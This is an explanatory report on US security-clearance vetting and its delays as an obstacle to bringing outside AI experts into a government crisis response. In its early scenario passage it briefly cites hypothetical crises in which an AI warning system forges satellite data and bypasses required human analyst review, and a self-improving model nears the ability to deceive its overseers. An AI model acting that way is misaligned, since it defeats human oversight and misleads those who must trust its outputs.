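# Security clearances and vetting delays in emergency staffing for an AI crisis

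## What security clearances are and why emergency staffing depends on them

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secret information up to a certain level. In the United States, civil servants, members of the armed forces and employees of private firms that do secret work for the government can hold clearances. Clearances are part of a wider process called personnel vetting, which every federal employee, contractor and service member goes through in some form (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, RAND). Vetting often takes months. Ordinary hiring can usually allow for the wait, but an emergency leaves little time for it. An emergency involving advanced AI is hard to staff because most of the people who understand the technology do not work for the government.

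Suppose thieves copy the weights of a company's unreleased AI model, which is unusually good at biological design. The weights are the file of learned numbers that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model. On Monday morning, a federal agency calls a machine-learning researcher at an American university and asks her to help judge how dangerous the theft is. She agrees and could be in Washington by Tuesday. But she has never held a security clearance, so she may not read the secret intelligence reports on who is trying to download the file. The computer logs that might show how the thieves got in belong to the company, which has its own rules about outsiders. She could easily spend the week discussing the problem in general terms with people who are not allowed to tell her the details.

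She is fictional, but the emergency comes from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal research institute LawAI that presents seven AI crises as plausible within two to five years. In another of the seven, a classified military warning system raises the alert level for two American task forces in the Indo-Pacific, supports the alert with forged satellite data and bypasses the required check by human analysts. An outside expert would then have to examine a secret system directly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis that starts inside a company. A developer lets a new model automate much of its own research, and tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. Most of the evidence would be on the company's computers. Neither work estimates how likely its scenarios are, but both show what information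 a responder would have to see and who would hold it.

### Levels of secrecy

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do. Under *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when there is significant doubt about which applies. Clearances have the same names, and someone cleared for Top Secret is also eligible for the two lower levels.

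Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence material that agencies keep inside formal control systems, and people need further approval to see it. It is not a fourth clearance level, although people often talk as if it were. Reports on who is downloading a stolen model might well be SCI, since they could reveal how the intelligence agencies found out. LawAI notes that crisis responders could need SCI approval for that kind of reason.

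The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has its own clearances, L and Q, which correspond roughly to Secret and Top Secret. It has a separate system because it handles Restricted Data, the nuclear-weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act protects under separate rules. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the presidential order on access to secrets, counts material protected under that act as classified information. These clearances matter for AI because the department also runs the National Laboratories, which LawAI lists among the government's main centres of AI expertise. An expert called to one of them might need a Q clearance where another agency would require a Top Secret clearance.

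### Eligibility, access and need to know

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a clearance as a determination that someone is eligible for access to classified information. It does not by itself permit them to read any document. Walsh and colleagues use the word slightly differently, saying that a person first becomes eligible and receives the clearance only once an agency has sponsored them for a post that requires it. Separate terms are clearer: "eligibility" for the government's finding about the person, and "access" for permission to see particular classified information.

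The 1995 order sets three conditions for access. The person must have been found eligible after a background investigation, must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and must have a need to know. Under the order, a person has a need to know when someone who already holds the information determines that the person requires it to perform or assist in an authorized government task. Rank does not establish a need to know, so a senior official with Top Secret eligibility has no right to browse. Before handing over a document, its holder must check both the requester's eligibility and the reason for the request.

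The order also includes a separate concept, "need for access", which is easy to confuse with need to know. The agency determines need for access before anyone investigates the candidate, by deciding whether the job requires Secret information, Top Secret information, or neither. Need to know concerns a specific report or system, and the holder of that information decides it at the end.

For the researcher in the example, most of this would go quickly. Officials who have asked for her help can readily say why she needs the reports, and she can sign the agreement in minutes. Establishing her eligibility takes longer because investigators have to look into her life. A former CIA official, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, lists what they may examine: jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use.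 They may also interview her neighbors, friends and family. In *Personnel Vetting*, a statement to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, Czyz (2026) reports that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025.

### Why nobody can apply alone

She could not have prepared for Monday by applying years earlier, because individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own, according to the *FAQs* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) gives to company security officers. A sponsor must request the clearance and explain why the job requires it. The sponsor can be a government agency or a company that the government has approved for classified work. A company can sponsor an employee who needs classified information for a contract. It can also sponsor a recruit if it has committed in writing to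 hire them, the recruit has accepted in writing, and work will begin within 30 days of the government granting eligibility. Only the government may grant, deny or revoke a clearance.

A university researcher has no classified contract, so her sponsor would probably be the agency that called her. The 1995 order gives agencies wide latitude because its definition of "employee" includes consultants, contractors, grant recipients and, if the agency's head so decides, any other category of person who acts for the agency. She must be a US citizen, except in rare cases when the government grants a foreign expert limited access.

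The same order also lets sponsors request eligibility only for "a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access" and prohibits requests beyond actual requirements. Agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work requires. These limits make sense in normal times, because each additional person who knows a secret increases the risk of a leak. But they make it harder to plan for emergencies, because an expert who might be useful in a possible crisis does not obviously have a foreseeable need for access. The order does allow eligibility for temporary work, such as a single classified project, with a fixed date or event at which it ends. Even then, the investigation has to meet the usual standard, so a short assignment does not by itself justify a shorter investigation.

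### The agencies involved

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, conducts about 2 million background investigations a year, which Czyz gives as 95 percent of the government's total. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency have authority to conduct some or all of their own. Investigators collect information, and a separate official, often in the sponsoring agency, decides whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. DCSA has its own adjudicators for contractors' employees.

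The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's intelligence agencies, sets the standards that adjudicators apply. These are 13 guidelines on subjects including foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. The director has also issued guidance on when one agency should accept another's clearance decision, and the director's office collects data on how long agencies take to process clearances.

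The Office of Personnel Management is the government's human-resources agency. Its main concern is suitability, meaning whether someone's character and conduct fit them for federal work of any kind. Suitability is judged separately from eligibility for access to classified information, so even an expert who never handles classified material will face some vetting before working for an agency. The office also used to run most background investigations. In 2015 intruders compromised its records, including vetting files on more than 22 million people, and the Defense Department took over the investigations in 2019.

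The fourth body is the Security, Suitability, and Credentialing Performance Accountability Council, which a 2008 executive order created to coordinate reforms across agencies. Since 2018 it has led an overhaul called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which aims in part to bring new hires on board faster. The council planned to finish by the end of fiscal year 2026 but has moved the date to the end of fiscal year 2028.

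### Surge staffing and where the experts are

Surge staffing means bringing in extra qualified people for urgent work for a limited time. It is also needed outside AI. Each new president has to fill White House posts at once, and the former CIA official points out that those posts can't reasonably sit vacant for six or seven months while investigators finish background checks. With AI, though, the shortage is of expertise as much as of staff.

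LawAI gives several reasons not to rely on hiring enough specialists in advance. The most obvious is pay. Top researchers at leading AI companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. Permanent staff would also lose touch with a fast-moving field, since the newest systems are in the companies. Nobody knows which skills the next crisis will require. LawAI sorts the relevant people into eight groups, from specialists who test models for dangerous abilities to those who trace contaminated training data. Few people cover more than part of that range, and fewer still combine AI with biology or cybersecurity at a high level.

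The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI was writing. One LawAI interviewee called it the government's leading group for assessing AI. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but some have since left. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. Others work independently or at universities, nonprofit groups and federally funded research centers such as RAND and MITRE, which are private institutions that work mainly for the government. The federally funded centers are probably the easiest place to find help fast, because many of their staff already hold clearances, but LawAI doubts that they could supply enough people alone.

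The evidence that most of the expertise is outside the government is incomplete. LawAI relied on interviews and public information, and it calls its own map of outside talent a best guess. It found no complete list of cleared AI specialists even within the government. Companies are reluctant to describe their teams, and the National Security Agency keeps its teams secret, so an outsider could undercount the government's experts. However, the government would need a very large hidden workforce to have most of the expertise, and the officials LawAI interviewed complained of shortages.

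### Two separate gates

A government clearance would let the researcher read the intelligence reports, but it would not entitle her to see anything that belongs to the company. Under the 2009 order, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. A private developer's model weights and internal test results would not ordinarily qualify. They are trade secrets, and the company decides who sees them. It may want its own background check, a confidentiality agreement or approval from its security staff before it gives her access to the systems that thieves have just broken into.

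Conversely, an engineer whom the company trusts with its most valuable files still needs a clearance to read a Secret report about who stole them. Responders to the malfunctioning military system would mainly need a clearance, while those dealing with the runaway research model would mainly need the company's permission. Responders to the theft of the weights could need both. They may also face other obstacles. LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes take three to six months, and outside experts often own shares that create conflicts of interest.

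The telephone call on Monday raises many practical questions. What happens between the sponsor's request and the first day of access, and why do cases pile up? Can she start work on an interim clearance, and would a second agency accept the first one's decision? Would a clearance from an earlier job still count? Some experts are not citizens, and others would rather not answer vetting questions at all. It also matters how AI companies check the people they let in, and how the United Kingdom handles the same problems. Two larger questions depend on the answers: how much of the work in an AI crisis would require classified information, and whether a government could vet experts beforehand, while they keep their ordinary jobs.

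## From sponsorship to first day of access: the steps and the time each takes

The agency that called the researcher on Monday wants her to read intelligence reports, so she needs Top Secret eligibility and approval for SCI. Her case has three main phases: initiation, in which the agency collects her information and sends it to investigators; investigation; and adjudication. She then needs the SCI approval, a briefing, a signed agreement, a computer account and a secure room. The official statistics cover only the time up to the decision on her eligibility.

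### The request and the questionnaire

Once the agency decides that the job requires access to Top Secret information, it invites her to complete an online questionnaire, Standard Form 86. The form asks where she has lived and worked over the past ten years and who can confirm it. It also covers her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. She signs releases that let investigators see her records.

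Officials at five agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its 2025 audit, *Personnel Security Clearances*, that applicants typically take 3 to 10 days to finish the form. Correcting mistakes takes another 2 to 5 days. DCSA officials found errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the U.S. Agency for International Development found them in 50 percent.

She can give her fingerprints while she works on the form. If they are missing, the investigators may send the whole package back. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), other common reasons for rejection are incomplete packages and requests for the wrong level of investigation. Investigators rejected 2.9 percent of forms between April and June 2026, and rejected cases took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. This phase is the easiest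 to shorten in an emergency. If the researcher finishes the form over a weekend and the sponsor checks it the next morning, they could save a week or two.

The government is replacing the form with a simpler questionnaire that will eventually fill in information the government already holds. Agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires in those three months, and the council does not plan to use them for all vetting until September 2027.

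A company can't avoid the wait by sponsoring extra people in case it needs them later. *DCSA Processing Times*, a July 2026 article by Jones for a site that advertises jobs for cleared workers, quotes the federal rule that contractors must not use their requests to establish "a cache of cleared employees".

### The investigation

DCSA would probably investigate the researcher. Its staff run automated checks of criminal, credit and other government records. For a Top Secret case, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. Secret-level investigations rely mainly on records, which is one reason they take less time.

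Investigators can do much of this at the same time, so the investigation lasts about as long as its slowest part. The credit report may arrive on the first day, but a former employer may take a month to return a call. In its *Strategic Execution Plan*, DCSA (2026) set out to make virtual interviews the default, which should at least cut travel and make appointments easier to arrange.

Early results can sometimes support a temporary decision, made under separate rules, that lets a person start work. The final decision has to wait until the investigators have finished.

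### Adjudication under the 13 guidelines

An adjudicator compares the completed file with 13 guidelines. Three concern loyalty: whether the applicant is loyal to the United States, whether people or governments abroad could put pressure on her, and whether she favors another country. Seven concern her private life and character, namely her debts, drinking, drug use, crimes, mental health, sexual conduct, and general honesty and reliability. The other three cover how she has looked after secrets, how she uses computer systems, and whether any outside work conflicts with her duties.

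Each guideline describes facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Large unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, because someone short of money may be easier to bribe. The concern is smaller if the debts came from an illness or a lost job and the applicant has acted responsibly to repay them. The adjudicator considers the applicant's whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

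Few cases end in refusal. Perry Russell-Hunter directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed refusals for contractors' employees. He told a March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), published by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The rate for new applicants could be lower, since his figure includes people who already held clearances. Even so, most of the delay falls on people whom the government will approve.

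When DCSA intends to deny a contractor's employee a clearance, it must give its reasons in writing, and Russell-Hunter's office reviews them before the case goes further. Over the previous year the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors. It finished 95 percent of the reviews in under 45 days. An applicant with a disputed record can therefore expect to wait extra weeks at the least.

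Adjudication has become the longest phase for contractors' employees. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026 that their Top Secret cases averaged 20 days in initiation, 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication, while their Secret cases averaged 21, 59 and 117. The site's *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) had shown investigation taking longer than adjudication for contractors. A new counting method may explain part of the change, but a DCSA official gave the March meeting a more direct explanation, that the agency had sent adjudicators a large number of finished cases as it worked through its open investigations.

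### The polygraph, SCI approval and a place to work

Some agencies also require a polygraph examination, in which an examiner records the applicant's bodily responses to questions. The former CIA official who described his own vetting for Homeland Security Newswire had to take one to join the CIA, and his whole vetting process took about six months. An agency can schedule the polygraph while the investigation is still running if an examiner is available. ClearanceJobs says polygraph backlogs are one reason many candidates wait longer than the averages.

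Top Secret eligibility does not by itself give a researcher access to SCI. Jones explains that, under the rules for contractors, the government authority responsible for the material decides who may have access to it. The sponsor has to nominate the researcher and say which compartments she needs. Jones found no published figure for how long these decisions take.

There is some evidence that SCI nominations can be slow for administrative reasons. At the March meeting, according to ISOO, an industry representative complained that the military departments had left inefficiencies in the nominations unresolved for more than a year. A Defense Department official replied that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, recovering working time he valued at about $100 million a year. The minutes do not give the number of days before or after the change, so the pilot shows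 only that much of the delay in that one department was avoidable.

Once the authority approves the researcher, a security officer briefs her on the rules for the material, and she signs the nondisclosure agreements. This takes hours. The agency can prepare the nomination, reserve a desk and draft the account request during the investigation. She still can't open a Top Secret document until she has eligibility, or an SCI report until she has the further approval and the briefing.

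She must also read the reports in an approved room on an approved computer system. An agency in Washington will usually have both. If she has to work at an AI company or a university, someone may have to build or approve the space first. An industry representative told the March meeting that facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. DCSA takes an average of 64 days to authorize a contractor's classified computer system. Congress has created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared classified infrastructure without building their own facilities.

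### When an organization needs a clearance too

If the agency takes the researcher on directly and she works in its offices, her university does not need a clearance. But if the government gives a company a classified contract for its engineers to carry out, the company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that an organization may have access to classified information at a given level. Approval of a secure room is a separate process.

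A company can't apply for a facility clearance without a sponsor, according to an article in the National Law Review. The sponsor, either a government contracting office or a cleared contractor, must show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. Once DCSA accepts the request, the company has 20 days to submit its ownership chart, governing documents, security agreement, list of senior managers and a form on foreign interests. DCSA reviews the package between roughly day 20 and day 45. If the package is incomplete, the company gets one chance to correct it. If it fails again, it must find a sponsor and start over.

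Certain managers must hold clearances at least as high as the one the company wants. They normally include the most senior executive, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. DCSA can't grant a final facility clearance until all of them have final eligibility, so one manager's slow investigation can delay the company's clearance. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance once these managers have interim eligibility and the company has no unresolved foreign ownership, control or influence.

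The foreign-ownership condition could delay an AI start-up. When private equity is involved, DCSA must identify everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more at every level of ownership. Foreign money in a venture capital fund may count, even if the fund is American. Such investment does not disqualify a company, but the remedies, which include special agreements that limit the investor's control, take time to negotiate. DCSA may soon have more of this work, because in May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending these checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million.

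In its plan, DCSA aims to finish facility and foreign-ownership vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It would then put any required remedies into effect in an average of 45 days. These targets are tied to a computer system that DCSA expects to complete by the end of September 2027. Even if DCSA meets them, a company whose managers have never held clearances would still have to wait for them to be cleared.

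### What the published times measure

The latest figures from the Performance Accountability Council cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year. They put Top Secret clearances in a high-risk group. The moderate-risk group contains Secret clearances and some positions of public trust that involve no secrets.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for the fastest 90 percent of DCSA's high-risk investigations and 40 for moderate-risk ones. The council's main report for the same quarter gives 67 and 49. It does not explain the difference, but the lower figures may describe the end of the quarter. The council's previous report gave 57 and 44 days "by the end of the quarter", while the newer report gives 90 and 51 for that same quarter.

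Investigation times cover only one phase of vetting. The council's end-to-end time runs from when an agency begins collecting information from an applicant to when it records the decision. DCSA tracks contractor times separately and presents them to the industry committee.

| What the clock measures | Cases counted | Period | Top Secret or high-risk (days) | Secret or moderate-risk (days) | Source |
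|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | DCSA, fastest 90% | Apr–Jun 2026 | 60 or 67 | 40 or 49 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Investigation only | DCSA, all cases | Apr–Jun 2026 | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |
| End-to-end | Government-wide, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
| End-to-end | Government-wide, fastest 90% | Jan–Mar 2026 | 148 | 85 | Performance Accountability Council |
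| End-to-end | Contractors only, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| End-to-end | Contractors only, all cases | Reported Sept 2026 | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |

If the agency had called the researcher on Monday, October 5, 2026, and her case had taken the latest government-wide average of 148 days, she would have received her eligibility on March 2, 2027. At the contractor average of 243 days, she would have received it in June. Neither date includes the SCI approval. The council's end-to-end targets are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones, so even a system that met them would be far too slow for a two-week crisis.

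The law sets no deadline either. Jones notes that Congress repealed its 60-day standard in December 2023 and that the replacement law does not set a number of days.

The improvement from 205 days to 148 is uncertain because, according to Jones, the council's previous report had given the same January to March figures, 148 and 85, as projections. The projections may have been exactly right, or the council may not have replaced them with measurements. The council projects 146 and 82 days for April to June. There is better evidence that investigations themselves became faster, since the high-risk average for the fastest 90 percent fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026.

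The contractor figures don't show whether waits lengthened, because 227 days leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and 243 includes them. Both put a new Top Secret case at more than seven months. Federal agencies have delays too. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the backlog in September 2026 at the agency that helps defend civilian government networks.

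### The slowest tenth

The practice of averaging only the fastest 90 percent of cases goes back to a standard that Congress set in 2004. The council began moving to averages of all cases with its report on April to June 2026, which gave investigation times calculated both ways. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, which implies that the slowest 10 percent averaged about 217 days. The same calculation for moderate-risk cases gives about 129 days.

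The researcher might well be in that tenth. Suppose she took her doctorate in another country, has a brother who still lives there, and publishes with colleagues at foreign universities. Investigators would have to confirm years of her life through records and people they can't easily reach. The adjudicator would then have to judge whether any of these ties could expose her to pressure. A 217-day investigation plus the contractor averages for the other two phases would take about a year.

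Her ties may not slow the case that much, and the council does not publish separate times for applicants with foreign connections. The claim that they are overrepresented among the slow cases is an inference from what the work involves, but it is strong enough that anyone planning to recruit AI specialists with international careers should not rely on the 60-day or 67-day figure.

### How reliable the figures are

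From October 2023 to December 2025, GAO examined the statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses to oversee clearances. It selected seven agencies for variety: DCSA, two cabinet departments (Energy and the Treasury), one intelligence agency and three independent civilian agencies, including the General Services Administration. Because of how GAO selected them, the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole government.

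The auditors recalculated 305 statistics for April to June 2024 from the agencies' records of individual cases. The office's figure was inaccurate for 118 of them and incomplete for another 73, or 63 percent in total. More than half of the inaccurate figures were off by 50 percent or more.

The data on time were worse, with 36 of 42 statistics inaccurate. A single mistake at DCSA accounted for 30 of them. The guidance told agencies to remove the tenth of cases with the longest end-to-end times and to use the remaining cases for every average. DCSA instead removed the slowest tenth of each phase separately, so a case with a very long investigation, for example, dropped out of the investigation average. This made every phase look shorter than it was. GAO found that initiation at the General Services Administration took an average of 36 days, not the official 28. The mistake also led the director's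 office to conclude wrongly that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors.

The error affected figures for fiscal years 2020 through 2024 and the timing data for 95 percent of clearances across the government. DCSA says it corrected the method for data from October 2024 onward, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 should be free of the error. These include the 206-day average for early 2025, which Czyz compared with a goal of 114 days.

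The audit also found that the official clock started too late, when the applicant submitted the form. This left out the time spent completing and correcting it, as much as 15 days. The director's office planned to start including this time in fiscal year 2026, but Jones could not establish whether the published 2026 figures already do. The auditors could check the totals against the case records, but not whether the records were accurate.

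GAO made four recommendations, including a process for testing the reliability of agencies' data. The director's office neither agreed nor disagreed with them. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in July 2026 GAO was still pressing the office to act on GAO's priority recommendations about vetting. The numbers also keep changing after publication. The council first gave the average end-to-end time for a Secret clearance in late 2025 as 104 days, then three months later as 92. Jones found no mention of the revision in either of the newer documents. The 2026 figures are the best available, but differences of about ten days between them mean little.

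### What AI tools have sped up

DCSA has begun using AI in its background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an agency official who said the aim was to have AI "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The article appeared in June 2026, and high-risk investigations completed that quarter still took an average of 82 days, so the headline's "months to hours" can't describe whole investigations. Some individual tasks may well have become that much faster.

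AI probably does not explain most of the recent improvement either. Investigation times had already fallen sharply by June, after DCSA reduced its number of open cases. The agency's plan from that month still called for a set of AI pilots, at least ten of which should be in regular use by March 2027. DCSA also promises in the plan that "people will own every trust decision", so adjudicators keep the final judgment.

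A better-documented tool is eVetting, which can approve applicants with no problems in their files, or only minor ones, without manual review by an adjudicator. It applies rules that senior vetting officials have approved and needs no machine learning. The Performance Accountability Council reports that people with qualifying cases start work more than 20 days sooner. By June 2026, 39 of a targeted 68 agencies were using the tool. The rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and moderate-risk positions of public trust, so the researcher's Top Secret case would still go to a human adjudicator.

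## How clearance backlogs form and shrink

The researcher's case may sit untouched for much of the time between her application and a decision. It waits first for an investigator and then, after the investigation, for an adjudicator. The length of each wait depends mainly on how many cases are ahead of hers and how fast staff finish them.

Strictly speaking, a clearance agency's inventory is all its open cases, and its backlog is the part that staff can't finish on schedule. Officials and journalists often call the whole inventory the backlog. An agency with a million cases a year will always have tens of thousands open, and DCSA's target is an inventory of about 100,000.

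### The arithmetic of a queue

A rule from queueing theory called Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, who proved it in 1961, connects the inventory to the wait:

average wait in days = cases open ÷ cases finished per day

If 1,000 cases are open and staff finish 20 a day, a case takes 50 days on average. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whatever order staff take the cases in and however much the cases differ. It requires cases to arrive about as fast as staff finish them, so that the number of open cases stays roughly level.

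Both numbers must also count the same kinds of case, so the law is easy to misapply to clearances. Czyz reported that DCSA conducts about 2 million investigations a year, or about 5,500 a day. The Performance Accountability Council reported more than 152,000 open cases in April to June 2026. Dividing the open cases by the daily rate gives a wait of 28 days, but DCSA's investigations that quarter averaged 57 days for moderate-risk cases and 82 for high-risk ones.

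The 2 million figure probably includes many checks that hardly wait. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026), which DCSA's acting director at the time gave to a House committee, breaks down the agency's 2.6 million "investigation activities" in fiscal year 2025. About 1.6 million were Special Agreement Checks, which quickly verify a person's criminal history. The other 1 million or so, about 2,740 a day, were 426,400 Secret investigations, 142,800 Top Secret investigations, 423,300 suitability investigations and 7,600 narrower inquiries into specific issues.

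| Work counted in a year | Finished per day | Wait with 121,000 open | Wait with 152,000 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million investigations | 2,740 | 44 days | 55 days |
| "Around 2 million" | 5,479 | 22 days | 28 days |
| 2.6 million, including quick checks | 7,123 | 17 days | 21 days |

The first row comes closest to the published times. Weighting the 57-day and 82-day averages by the number of cases at each level gives about 63 days. Those averages leave out low-risk jobs, whose simpler investigations should lower the overall figure, so 55 days is a reasonable estimate.

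The table has two inventory columns because the council published two figures for the same quarter, 121,000 open cases in its main report and more than 152,000 in its supplement. The supplement's figure probably includes the 27,000 follow-up cases that arose from continuous vetting alerts, although the council's footnote limits it to initial investigations. The latest rise looks more serious in the supplement, where the count went from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000, than in the main report, where it went from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter.

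The steady-state condition did not hold in that quarter either. Published times cover finished cases, many of which entered the queue months earlier. In 2025, DCSA was working through old cases, which kept the averages high even as the queue shrank. In the spring of 2026, average times fell while the inventory grew. The council expects the larger inventory to slow investigations in later quarters, so someone who applies in October 2026 may wait longer than the latest averages.

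### Demand after 2001

A backlog grows when more cases arrive or when staff finish fewer of them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the main problem was demand. The Washington Times (2004) reported about 800,000 clearance requests in fiscal year 2003. The Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Security Service, which then handled investigations for the Defense Department, together had 4,200 people to process them. GAO estimated that the job needed 8,000.

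Top Secret clearances, which take longer, also made up a larger share of requests from agencies and contractors. According to GAO's *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2004), the average time to clear a contractor's employee rose from 319 days in fiscal year 2001 to 375 in 2003. By March 2004 the contractors' backlog was roughly 188,000 cases, counting only overdue work: 101,000 late investigations, 25,000 late adjudications and 61,000 overdue reinvestigations not yet submitted. The auditors also blamed poor forecasts, which kept the Defense Department from matching its workforce to the number and type of requests.

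GAO estimated that the Defense Department had about 270,000 late investigations and 90,000 late adjudications in September 2003, but nobody knew the full size of the backlog because each agency had its own definition of late.

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law called on agencies, as far as practical, to decide at least 90 percent of applications within an average of 60 days. It allowed 40 days for investigation and 20 for adjudication, according to GAO's 2017 audit *Personnel Security Clearance Reform*. In January 2005 GAO added the Defense Department's clearance program to its list of high-risk government operations. The next month the department transferred its investigations and about 1,800 positions to the Office of Personnel Management.

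The system did recover. ClearanceJobs describes about 160,000 open cases as the normal workload in fiscal year 2014, when Secret investigations took 28 days and Top Secret investigations averaged 77 days.

### The lost contractor, the breach and the 2018 peak

The next backlog began with a loss of capacity. USIS, a private company, was the personnel office's main contractor for background investigations. In 2014 the government sued it, claiming its employees had "dumped" at least 665,000 checks, meaning they passed them on as complete without the required review. The company settled for $30 million in 2015, according to *27 and Counting*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). USIS had filed for bankruptcy by then.

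The personnel office had already declined to extend the company's contract in 2014. Miller, a former official there, told Federal News Network that the office's director, Katherine Archuleta, knew a backlog would follow because officials had briefed her. In his own briefing, he had projected a backlog of 800,000 cases. Smaller contractors charged more, and Miller put the cost of the decision at $100 million.

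In 2015, intruders breached the office's vetting files. These files contain what applicants disclose about their relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach or pressure. According to FEDweek, GAO attributed much of the backlog's growth to the loss of the contractor and the effects of the breach.

GAO counted 190,000 open cases in August 2014 and more than 709,000 in September 2017. On average, about 460 more cases arrived each day than staff finished. That daily shortfall, only a sixth of the number of cases DCSA now finishes in a day, nearly quadrupled the queue in just over three years.

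Waiting times grew about as much as Little's law would predict. According to ClearanceJobs, when more than 700,000 cases were open, the inventory was 4.4 times its normal size and the average Secret investigation took 132 days, 4.7 times the 28 days it took in fiscal year 2014.

The National Background Investigations Bureau, which by then ran investigations from within the personnel office, hired more investigators and expanded its contracts. Contractors still did about 60 percent of its investigative work, according to ClearanceJobs' *Personnel Security Problems* (2017). GAO criticized the bureau for having no plan to reduce the backlog and no goal for its total capacity. In January 2018 GAO added the government-wide clearance process to its high-risk list. The inventory peaked at 725,000 cases that April.

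### The fall to 98,000 and the rise in 2026

By March 2019 the inventory was down to about 528,000, according to GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*. It continued to fall after the Defense Department took over investigations later that year, but then grew again to 291,200 in September 2024.

In October 2024, a team of DCSA investigators, adjudicators and other staff began looking for the causes of delay (DCSA 2025). They found that the agency was doing a good deal of unnecessary work. It was reinvestigating people who could have gone into continuous vetting and opening investigations of people who already had an equal or higher one under way. It also continued some investigations after the requesting agency had lost jurisdiction over the person.

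DCSA changed the online application system to order fewer reinvestigations automatically. It also cut duplicate reviews of investigators' work and the time staff spent on less essential tasks. By April 21, 2025, the inventory was down to 222,700.

The drop in reinvestigation requests explains only part of the fall in DCSA's inventory. Agencies requested 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 337 in the last three, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If requests had stayed at the earlier level, DCSA would have received about 19,000 more over the last nine months of the year, but its inventory fell by about 106,000 in that period. Some reinvestigations need extensive field work, however, so ending them probably saved more staff time than the count suggests.

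The council credits the fall to DCSA's reforms. But the federal workforce also shrank in 2025, which should have reduced new requests, and the council's figures don't separate the two effects. The timing of the next rise suggests that demand mattered. The supplement's count reached its low of 98,000 in January 2026, and according to ClearanceJobs, DCSA officials told contractors that requests for initial investigations had been higher since February.

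The council gives several reasons for the rise, including requests from the military and other agencies for mission-critical work, seasonal hiring and position upgrades. Follow-up on continuous vetting alerts also contributed. Open follow-up cases increased from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, which would account for about a third of the rise in the supplement's count.

Clearances can still be slow when the investigations inventory is small, because adjudicators have a separate queue. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) notes that adjudication times for contractors' employees rose at the end of 2025, when the investigations inventory was close to its low.

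### The delayed computer system

The 2015 breach also led to the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system on which much of the current reform depends. In 2016 the president made the Defense Department responsible for the systems used in vetting, and the department began developing NBIS. Most federal agencies and more than 13,000 private organizations are supposed to use it.

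The department first expected to finish NBIS in 2019. DCSA took over the program in 2020 and then planned to deliver the system's initial functions by the end of fiscal year 2023 and retire the old systems a year later. It missed both dates and paused the program in early 2024. Since then it has focused on modernizing the old systems instead of building an entirely new one. It now plans to finish development by the end of September 2027 and shut down the old equipment in fiscal year 2028.

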